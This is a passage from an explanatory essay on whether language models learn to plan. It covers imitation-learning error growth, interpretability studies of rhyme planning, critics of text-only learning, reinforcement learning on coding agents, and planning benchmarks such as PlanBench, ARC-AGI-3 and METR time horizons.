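| Changing goals | Food one day, water the next | One task throughout, though the writers of the text had many goals |

When the trained network generates text, each token it produces becomes part of its next input. This feedback loop was absent during training. Roboticists had already analysed this problem in machines that learn by copying people.

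### How a copier's errors add up

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, such as a person's steering. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the policy's actions affect which situations it meets later, while the recordings contain only situations the expert met. As a result, the policy's losses can grow with the square of the task's length.

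To see why, suppose a copier makes a mistake with probability *e* at each of *T* steps, as long as it is still on the expert's path. A mistake takes it somewhere the recordings don't cover. Assume that it never finds its way back and loses 1 unit on every remaining step. A mistake at the first step loses *T* units, a mistake at the second loses *T* − 1, and so on. The expected loss is then at most

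*eT* + *e*(*T* − 1) + … + *e* = *eT*(*T* + 1)/2,

which grows roughly as *eT*². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses a sum of this kind to explain Ross and Bagnell's limit, which is *eT*² or *T*, whichever is smaller.

Now take a learner that trained in the situations its own actions lead to. It makes mistakes there at the same rate *e*, but it can get back on the path at once, so each mistake loses 1 unit. Its expected loss is *eT*. With *e* = 0.001, the two learners compare as follows:

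| Steps (*T*) | Copier that never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's upper limit | Learner that trained on its own states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1,000 | 1 |

At 100 steps the copier loses about 49 times as much, even though both learners make a mistake only once in a thousand steps. (The sum gives 5.05 rather than 4.9, because it ignores the fact that the copier can get lost only once.)

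*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) described a way to produce the second kind of learner. The learner acts, and an expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner then trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In tests on a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros., the method did better than earlier approaches.

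The guarantee for this learner is a loss of about *uTe*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road the expert can steer back within a few steps, so *u* is small. If the car has gone over a cliff, the expert can do nothing, so *u* can be as large as *T* and the guarantee is no better than the copier's. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case a learner that can question the expert has no advantage over one that only copies. So practice in the situations a learner's own actions lead to helps when mistakes are recoverable, but it protects much less against the fatal mistakes that arguments for embodiment tend to emphasise.

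The same thing can happen with sequences of symbols. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Matti Kääriäinen, in which a predictor trains with the correct previous output as its input and then has to use its own. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes applies to a string of binary digits in which each digit should repeat the one before. A predictor that miscopies one digit in a thousand gets an average of 0.1 digits wrong in a hundred if its input is the true digits, but 4.7 if its input is its own output, because every digit after a mistake is also wrong until a second mistake reverses the first. A language model trained by teacher forcing is in much the same position when it starts writing.

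Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used a similar argument in talks since 2023 to predict that language models will fail at long answers. If each token has a probability *e* of introducing an error that the model can't recover from, an answer of *n* tokens has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of being good. With *e* = 0.001, this is 90% for 100 tokens and 37% for 1,000.

The weak point is "irretrievably". People who write often notice a slip and correct it, so a model that has read their text has examples of recovery, whereas a car that copied a perfect driver has none. There are also usually many acceptable ways to continue a sentence. Even in control tasks, losses don't always grow like this, and in some later experiments, including Atari games, cloned policies fell no further behind on longer runs. (Robots may be worse off, because *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*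 (2025) proves that a cloned policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task when the movements vary continuously.)

These results are about reliability, which is different from planning. The learner that loses only *eT* could be acting entirely from habit, since it needs only a good response to each situation it reaches. And a system that plans could still go wrong if it was mistaken about where it was.

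### Text as a record of planners

People pursuing goals wrote much of the text that models train on, which is the basis of the main argument that predicting text could teach planning. Working out the same plan as a planner may help a model predict what the planner does next.

A network trained on written records of chess games has to predict each move. In a position with 30 legal moves, a network that knows only the rules gives each move a probability of 1/30, and its loss is 3.4 nats. If it can narrow a strong player's choice to two equally likely moves, its loss is 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours whatever computation improves the prediction, and for some positions that computation is looking ahead. The Leela chess network learned to look ahead in a similar way, while training to predict the choices of a search program.

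Planning would be useful to a text predictor, but that does not mean training will produce it. A network may instead recognise good moves from having seen thousands of similar positions, as strong players often do. Only a small share of tokens depend on a plan, and a network can lower its average loss more easily by learning grammar and facts first. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suspect that models learn to plan only after they have run out of simpler ways to reduce their loss.

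Teacher forcing may further weaken the pressure to plan, as Hanna and Ameisen note, citing earlier work by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan. Take the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". A model that has not planned ahead might give "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. Its loss on that token is 0.92, but it then reads "an" regardless of its prediction, which makes "accountant" easier to predict. If it had been generating the text, it would probably have chosen "a" and then had to use another word or make a grammatical error. A system that must continue from its own "a" is under more pressure to choose the noun first.

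### Preparing for later words

Even so, training does give a network some reason to prepare. A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, processes a text position by position, and each position can read what the network computed at earlier ones. Write ℓ*ⱼ* for the loss at position *j*, and θ*ᵢ* for the network's parameters as it uses them at position *i*. Training changes the parameters in proportion to the sum of

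∂ℓ*ⱼ*/∂θ*ᵢ* over every *j* from *i* onwards.

The terms in which *j* is larger than *i* reward the network for computing something now that will reduce its loss later. So the network's internal computations have delayed consequences during training, although its outputs do not.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how much these terms matter. Earlier researchers had found that they could partly predict a model's later tokens from its present internal activity. Wu and colleagues call the two possible explanations pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes things for the sake of later tokens, even though they don't help with the present one. With breadcrumbs, it computes only what helps with the present token, and this happens to be useful later as well. To tell the two apart, they trained some models "myopically",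 which means removing every term in which *j* is larger than *i*. A myopic model can use breadcrumbs but has no incentive to pre-cache.

They first tried an artificial task that required preparation. At each position, the network received a random number *x*. With probability *p*, it had to output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten previous numbers, and otherwise it only had to repeat its current number. A small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when needed. With *p* = 0.3, ordinary training produced an error of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic training and 1.26 for a network that always answered zero. Even at *p* = 0.01, when a given sine had a 90% chance of never being needed, the network learned to compute the sines in advance.

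The network stores information that may or may not be useful later, much as an animal learns in the morning about food, water and predators without knowing what it will need in the evening. This is a form of preparation, but it does not involve choosing between options.

Preparation mattered much less in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained a small model of the GPT-2 design, with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. Its average loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. The first model typically gave the true token a probability of about 3.8%, and the second about 3.3%. A model that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94% of the ordinary model's benefit from reading earlier text, without preparing for what came later.

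Wu and colleagues also tested how much accuracy the ordinary model loses on the next token by preparing for later ones. They trained a new model to predict only the next token, using the information the ordinary model had stored. It improved on the ordinary model by just 0.02, so the ordinary model was losing very little.

When the comparison was repeated on models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size. Even the largest of these models is small by 2026 standards, and passages of 64 tokens leave little room for preparation to help. The results are therefore good evidence that small models do little preparation, but only weak evidence about large ones.

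### Rhymes chosen before the line

Rhyming verse is a better place to look for planning, because a poet who doesn't think of the rhyme until the last word will often get stuck. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic examined how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes a couplet. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

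To see how the model got there, the researchers built a second, more readable network that imitates its internal computations. The second network has 30 million features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. They traced which features led to "rabbit", then tested the result by altering the corresponding activity in the original model.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model write a line that led to "habit". The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons. So the model had a target word and chose earlier words to reach it.

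They then injected "green" or "rabbit" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, it normally wrote a line ending in "night", but with "green" injected, it wrote one about a meadow. In the rabbit couplet, the same kind of change at other positions had no effect, so the model chose the final word at the line break.

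This is causal evidence, which is much stronger than finding that activity predicts a later word. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are a biased selection. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also received further training after learning to predict text, so its early choice of rhymes can't be attributed to prediction alone.

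Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for this kind of evidence. They point out that a probe could easily predict the later outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though counting needs no plan. They require both forward planning, in which an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word, and backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that a probe can detect from internal sites that change the output when altered.

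They tested Qwen-3, a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on sentences like the one about the accountant. All the models were good at choosing "a", but only the version with 14 billion parameters reliably chose "an" when the following noun required it. The two smallest always chose "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. Boosting random features had no such effect.

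Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence of planning when models wrote couplets. They gave the models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter version completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme. The models began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending directed the models' attention to the sound that ended the first line, and the models then produced a matching word.

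Steering the larger models towards a different rhyme sound worked about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. It also changed the words in the middle of the line, but the new words did not lead towards the new ending. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme again, it was no more likely to produce that rhyme after the altered line than after the original one. They found some signs of preparation over shorter spans, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

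*What's the Plan?* (2026) reports evidence of both forward and backward planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering changed both the rhymes the models produced and their answers to questions. Different criteria may explain part of the disagreement. *What's the Plan?* counts backward planning as successful if the intermediate words make the target more likely. Hanna and Ameisen also required the whole line to suit the new rhyme better than the old line did. Models of this size evidently do prepare some words in advance, but how far ahead and how well they do so is still disputed.

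### Several candidates, but is it search?

Most experiments on language models test whether the model anticipates a single target, while planning involves comparing several options. A model that settles on "accountant" and then writes "an" has thought ahead, but the result is not evidence that it considered another noun.

The couplet about the rabbit comes closest, because "rabbit" and "habit" were active together as candidates, and removing one let the other take over. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as the model considering multiple possibilities. But nobody has shown that the model worked out what line each word would need, judged which line was better, and chose on that basis. The rats whose place cells switched between two paths raised the same problem.

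The Sokoban network also had competing candidates, but researchers could watch it extend a route, meet a wall and erase the route. The equivalent in a couplet would be a model starting towards "rabbit", finding that no sensible line ends there, and switching to "habit" before writing anything. Experimenters could test for this with first lines whose most obvious rhyme makes no sense in context, but none of the experiments described here did so.

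Hanna and Ameisen's results are also evidence against general-purpose search in models of this size. The mechanisms for "an" and for couplets were different, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning piecemeal, starting with tasks that are common in the training text.

These experiments deliberately exclude what a model writes down. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't pause before a difficult word as the Sokoban agent paused before a difficult level. But it can write more tokens. A model that lists two routes in words, follows each to its likely result and picks the better one is planning in the full sense, provided that the written comparison determines its choice. Text contains many examples of people reasoning this way, so a predictor can imitate them. Measuring how well it does so, before and after training by reward, requires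 tests of whole tasks rather than studies of single words.

### Does a text predictor need a world to act in?

Several influential critics of language models accept that the models predict well but argue that they lack something else. In the best-known case, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from the form of words can't learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. That intent usually concerns something outside language.

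They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It knows nothing about the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to cut the cable and reply in place of one of the people. It can keep up small talk. But then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. On Bender and Koller's account, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

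Bender and Koller's octopus example is about meaning, but it also matters for planning. To give good advice, the octopus needs to predict what would happen if someone sharpened a stick or lit it. It fails partly because the emergency is new. If the cable had carried thousands of conversations about bears, sticks and fires, the octopus might have learned to make such predictions without knowing what a bear is. So the practical question is how much a system can predict about new situations from descriptions of old ones.

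Ma and Narayanan accept that prediction needs no grounding, and treat the success of language models as proof. But they think an agent can learn what causes what only by acting and seeing what changes, and that a program that only manipulates symbols can't generalise beyond its training. They add that a purely predictive system has no goals of its own, so it has no reason to prefer one state of affairs to another. Neither point requires a body, though they concede that intelligence is likely to arise first in systems with bodies, because a digital environment with consistent rules is hard to build.

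The claim about causes is too strong. A learner that only observed events would struggle to tell whether umbrellas cause rain, but text also contains explanations and reports of experiments, so a text predictor can learn from other people's interventions. The more serious gap is in what text can teach a system about itself. A planner needs to know what will happen if it tries something itself, including how likely it is to fail, and text written before the system existed can't contain that information.

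A 2024 article by Giovanni Pezzulo and four colleagues on the limits of generative AI centres on the contrast between active and passive learning. They argue that the brain's model of the world exists to control the body, so it has to capture how an animal's actions change what the animal senses. An animal also tests its model every time it moves, because it can compare its prediction with what it senses next. They consider this link between the model and action essential to genuine understanding, and say that the passive models of generative AI lack it. The argument explains well why animals have reliable models of their own actions, but it gives less reason to think that a passive learner couldn't plan from a model that other people's actions had tested.

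Fellous and colleagues grant that language models seem to have an internal model of the world and of humans, though they note that not everyone agrees. They suggest that these models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, but that "actual" general intelligence may require a body. In their view, a system in feedback with its surroundings may develop internal models and run them forward to plan. But they don't give a test that would distinguish simulated from actual planning. A language model that compared options and chose by their results would be planning, whether its intelligence was simulated or actual.

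LeCun's objection is the one most directly about planning. In a 2022 paper he proposed a machine with a separate world model, which predicts the results of possible actions in abstract terms. Another module searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted results score best. A system that produces one token after another, with a fixed amount of computation for each, does no such search. LeCun expects machines to learn much of their world model by watching, for example from video, so he doesn't claim that a learner must act to acquire one. Ma and Narayanan place him among those who think acting in a simulated physical world would be enough.

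LeCun's claim is therefore the easiest of these critics' claims to refute with experiments on language models. Researchers could refute it by finding a network, trained only to predict text, that works through several options and rejects some because of their results. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning ability grows with model size. They also suggest that a model may face more pressure to plan when it trains on its own outputs and bad planning has consequences, as in reinforcement learning.

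## 2024–2026: language models trained by reward and by acting on computers

Since 2024, AI companies have put this kind of pressure on their language models. After a model has learned to predict text, it attempts tasks and is rewarded for the results. In the simpler form, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model also uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and sees what they return before choosing its next action. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a shift from treating a language model as a generator of single replies to treating it as a policy that makes decisions in a loop.

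### One coding episode

Suppose the task is to repair a program that gets delivery dates wrong in leap years. A typical episode might go like this:

1. The model receives the task as text, with a description of the commands it can use.
2. It writes a command that runs the program's tests. The harness, which is the software that feeds a model observations and carries out its chosen actions, runs the command and returns the output. Two tests have failed.
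3. The model opens a file, changes a line and runs the tests again. One still fails.
4. It changes a second line. Every test now passes, and the model declares that it has finished.
5. The harness runs further tests that the model has never seen. The reward is 1 if the program passes them all and 0 otherwise.

At each step, the model's input contains everything it has written so far and every reply from the tools.

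Next comes the update. A common method, called GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, give the score of attempt *i* as

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *m*) / *s*,

where *rᵢ* is its reward, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards. If one attempt in four succeeds, *m* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.43, so the successful attempt scores 1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. The update then makes what the model wrote in the successful attempt more likely and what it wrote in the failures less likely, in proportion to these scores. A limit on how far any probability can usefully move keeps each update small.

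This spreads credit crudely. If the successful attempt included a pointless command, that command gets the same credit as the edit that fixed the bug, just as a learner that credited a whole maze run at once would credit its wrong turns. The effect should average out over many episodes, because pointless commands turn up in failures too. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) criticises methods of this kind for overlooking the useful feedback that arrives after every tool call.

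If all four attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before reward can improve it, and its earlier training on human text usually makes those first successes possible.

### Which ingredients are present

The coding agent has no body, but it gets feedback because its edits change what the next test run shows. It also faces delayed consequences, since a careless change in step 3 may do no harm until the hidden tests in step 5. Its goal changes with each task's written instruction, whereas the Sokoban network always had the same goal.

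Mistakes in this kind of training mostly do no lasting damage. Engineers run each episode in a fresh copy of the files, so a model that deletes something important loses its reward but starts the next episode with everything intact. Damage can be irreversible within an episode, but training can include thousands of such episodes.

The files on a computer also usually stay as they are while a model writes ten thousand words of reasoning, whereas a predator would keep moving and a falling cup in front of a robot would keep falling. When the environment doesn't change during planning, the only drawback of planning for longer is the extra computation, so one would expect training to favour a lot of thinking.

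But a model that can retry without penalty has less need to plan, because it can run the tests instead of predicting whether an edit will work. Brooks recommended this approach when he called the world its own best model. An agent could become very good at trying things and correcting them without getting better at comparing options in advance. Evaluations that require a complete plan before the model sees any result therefore give the most direct evidence about planning.

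### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

The best-known planning test for language models is PlanBench, which researchers at Arizona State University began in 2022. Its main problems come from Blocksworld, an old puzzle in which a hand rearranges stacks by moving one block at a time. PlanBench has 600 of these problems with three to five blocks, and they take 2 to 16 steps to solve.

A model might have seen many such puzzles in its training text, so the researchers also disguised the problems by renaming everything. In the version printed in *PlanBench* (2022), picking up a block becomes "Attack", and holding one becomes "Pain". The rules stay the same, so the renaming doesn't affect a planning program that works only from the rules.

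OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model with this kind of reasoning training, in September 2024. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, compared it with the leading models of the time:

| Test | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 600 problems, plain | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| The same problems with misleading names | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| The same problems with random strings as names | 0% | 37.3% |
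| 110 plain problems with 6 to 20 blocks | Not reported | 23.6% |

Developers had already used reward to tune the earlier models to give answers that people preferred, so reward alone didn't make them plan. The new part seems to have been rewarding models for the results of long chains of reasoning.

o1-preview was still far from a dependable planner. When the researchers gave it 100 problems that had no solution, it recognised only 27 of them, and for 54 it wrote a full plan that couldn't work. A systematic search would have tried every option and found that no plan existed. Accuracy also fell sharply on plans of more than about 28 steps. In a first test on the same problems, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported costs of $42.12 per 100 problems for o1-preview and $0.65 for GPT-4o, an ordinary model. Fast Downward, a conventional planning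 program, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

Later models did much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models and conventional planners on 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Sokoban, deliveries by truck, and Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every step of their plans. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem.

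| System | Solved, plain | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's visible reasoning showed that it often recognised the disguised problems. It identified Sokoban, for example, from the structure of the rules, so it may have drawn on similar puzzles in its training text. But it recognised only four of the eight kinds of problem. Disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in those four kinds and by the same number in the other four, so familiarity can't explain most of its success.

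A model that writes a valid plan of more than 200 steps without seeing any intermediate result has at least kept track of what each step would do. The reasoning that Corrêa and colleagues read often followed a simple method, such as putting every block on the table and then building the target stacks. That method requires a world model but very little comparison of options. It is less suited to Sokoban, where one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Gemini solved 15 of 45 Sokoban problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

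Recent results are mixed. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested unaided models on disguised Blocksworld and found that Google's Gemini-3-flash solved 97.0% of problems but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3%. GPT-5.4 also did much worse across their four PlanBench tasks than GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model. This strange ranking may reflect how much reasoning each model did, or mistakes by the language model that marked the answers, so it is weak evidence about ability.

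*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models with reasoning training consistently beat those without it on both plain and disguised Blocksworld. QwQ-32B, an open model, typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens on a disguised problem before it found the solution. Smaller models trained to copy the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model did particularly badly on the disguised version, possibly because they learned by copying.

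### The same model, trained by copying or by reward

The models in these tables differ in size, training text and much else, so to find out what reward contributes, researchers have to train copies of one model in different ways. The usual alternative to reward is supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning with text: the model is trained to reproduce worked examples.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared training by reward with training by imitation, using copies of one 11-billion-parameter model. In one task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It named its moves by compass point in training, such as "northeast", but had to use "left" or "slightly right" in the test. Per-step accuracy on the unfamiliar version started at 80.8%. Training by reward raised it to 91.8%, and training by imitation cut it to 1.3%. In the other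 task, a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards, and the test changed the value of the face cards. Accuracy on the changed version went from 11.5% to 15.0% with reward and to 3.4% with imitation.

This is good evidence that imitation can make a model rigid. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the walker already had a route and only had to follow it.

Lin and colleagues suspected that the models trained by imitation had kept their skill but stopped using the instructions. They trained a model to play Sokoban with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told it to answer with numbers, while still accepting the old words without telling it. The model succeeded almost as often as before, so it could still play but was ignoring the new rule. Its training examples had always carried the same instructions, so it could learn to play without attending to them. When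 Lin and colleagues replaced the four words with random ones in every training example, the model could also play with unfamiliar names.

A model trained to copy only the correct moves on a 6-by-6 grid with one box did much worse on harder puzzles, which had a 10-by-10 grid or two boxes. A model trained to copy written reasoning as well did markedly better, and combining this with varied instructions matched or beat training by reward.

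But Lin and colleagues took the reasoning from a model that they had first trained by reward on the same tasks, and they kept only its correct solutions. So the model that copied the reasoning didn't have to act, although the model it learned from did.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why the two methods differ. It treats planning as finding a path between points on a map, and assumes that a model chooses its next point based only on its current position and destination. A model that perfectly imitates recorded paths then reproduces their frequencies. If 7 of 10 recorded walkers going from the ridge to the stream went through a swamp, the model does so 70% of the time, even if there is a better route. If the records lack a particular pair of position and destination, the model's choice could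 be anything.

They then prove that simple training by reward, with 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, is the same calculation as imitating the model's own successful attempts. Reward has an advantage in this setting only because the examples come from the model itself. As the model improves, it tries paths that nobody recorded, and the ones that work become new training data. But the model also settles on fewer and fewer of the correct paths, and this narrowing continues even after it makes no mistakes in training.

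The recorded paths in their set-up were random walks, so imitation had poor examples to copy. Still, the result fits Ross and colleagues' finding, from machines that copy drivers, that a learner gains from practising in the situations its own actions lead to. It also fits two explanations that *CARL* (2026) gives for why reward improved planning more than imitation did. The worked examples often gave only a final answer without the reasoning, and they listed one solution where several were valid, while a checker accepts any valid solution.

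Better scores on familiar kinds of problem don't amount to general planning, though. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 40,000 planning problems of ten kinds and then tested it on two kinds it had never seen:

| Training | New problems of the ten familiar kinds | Two unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
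| Imitation, three passes | 82.9% | 0% |
| Imitation in a shorter notation, three passes | 72.2% | 0% |
| One pass of imitation in the shorter notation, then reward | 78.1% | 0% |

Reward helped when both methods used the shorter notation, but neither method produced planning that carried over to unfamiliar problems. On those, the model mostly followed the rules but went in circles. It had learned what the actions do but not how to use them to reach a new goal, an ability that general-purpose search would provide.

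Belcamino and colleagues note that they tested only one small model, and that ten kinds of problem may be too few. The small number of kinds probably deserves more weight than the choice between imitation and reward, since Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that a learner falls back on special rules when its tasks vary little. Belcamino and colleagues also had to begin with imitation, because the untrained model almost never produced a valid plan and so almost never earned a reward. Chu and colleagues used imitation first too. None of these experiments is therefore a pure comparison of acting with copying.

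### Games with no instructions

PlanBench gives the rules in writing, whereas animals usually have to discover them. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of machine intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player must also discover the rules. The puzzles appear on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, and nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning. Later levels recombine the rules of earlier ones.

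The score depends on how few actions the player takes. As *Schema* (2026) sets out, level *l* of a game has weight *l*, and a player who completes it gets that weight multiplied by

min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²),

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the player's own. Take a game with three levels. A player who finishes the first as quickly as the human baseline, needs twice as many actions on the second, and never finishes the third gets (1 × 1 + 2 × ¼)/6, or 25%. Using ten times as many actions as people do is worth 1%. The rule makes actions expensive and leaves thinking free, so it rewards players that work things out before they move.

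People could solve every game. The best AI system scored 0.50% at the time of the launch, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put all of them below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on games that the foundation doesn't publish, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model scored 99.9% on another harness. The two figures differ in what the software lets the model remember:

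| Reasoning effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness treats every company's models alike, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that each developer built for its own models. It carries the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it grows too long.

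OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time, and it dropped the oldest moves once the record became long. Changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same scale.

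The standard figure is the right one for comparing models, and by that measure scores rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months. The higher figure is a better guide to what Astra can do when it remembers its own thoughts, as any animal does. It is a common mistake to compare a score from one column with a score from the other. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

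*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) reported that mindless strategies, such as repeating a single action, were enough to beat all 25 public games. This is a reason to distrust scores on the public set, but it is less of a problem for Astra's scores, which come from the unpublished games. On the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which blind repetition would be unlikely to achieve.

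Astra's notes are the most informative part of the evidence. It used its own compressed notation to record the rules it had discovered, along with ordered lists of moves to carry out. In a separate trial, it could also write and run programs. In a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and a fourth to compare these predictions with what happened on the screen.

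That is an explicit world model, tested against feedback and used for search, which makes it a very clear case of planning. However, part of the search ran in programs that Astra wrote rather than in the network, and the human testers had no such help. Astra has no body and faced no danger while playing.

ARC Prize doesn't treat the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games are small, nothing in them happens by chance, and each has a fixed goal. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model could cope with a world that changes while it thinks.

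### How long a task can be

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests models on tasks closer to everyday work, mostly in software. It times skilled people on these tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR calculates that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024.

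In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The newest figures therefore show that models have exceeded the test's range, but not by how much.

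The length of a task is also a poor measure of how far ahead a model plans. A person may need four hours to fix a program, but an agent might fix it through a hundred short rounds of editing and testing without ever planning more than one step ahead. These results are strong evidence that agents can keep working toward a goal for a long time when they get feedback, but weaker evidence of planning than a 200-step solution written without feedback.

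### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience, which they expect to matter far more than text. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. They credit human data with giving language models their breadth, but expect it to run out as a source of progress because a system that imitates people can't easily discover what people don't know. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects this view to a 2019 essay by Sutton, which argued that general methods that learn with a lot of computation eventually beat methods built on researchers' own ideas.

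In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models have no goals. In his view, a goal concerns the outside world, and an agent with a goal can tell that one action worked out better than another. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal, Sutton replied that it isn't, because the predictions don't influence the tokens that arrive.

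The claim that language models have no goals is correct for a network that has only learned to predict text, but it is much harder to maintain for a model that is rewarded for making a program pass hidden tests. The model's actions determine the result, some results are better than others, and the written instruction can set a different goal each time. Engineers chose the goal, but that doesn't show that the model has none, since animals' hunger comes from natural selection and nobody concludes that animals have no goals.

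Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI, answered a different part of the argument by pointing out that animals don't learn everything from experience either, since a newborn zebra can run within minutes. He credits evolution with most of what animals can do, and regards training on human text as a crude substitute for it. The experiments on imitation and reward partly support him, because reward did little for a model that hadn't first learned enough by imitation to succeed occasionally.

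Sutton has a better case on learning after training. Developers normally stop changing a model's network when they release it. When Astra discovers the rules of a game, it keeps them in its notes and hidden reasoning, without changing its network. Whatever it worked out is gone when the next game begins, whereas a rat that has learned a maze still knows it the next day.

### What outsiders can't attribute

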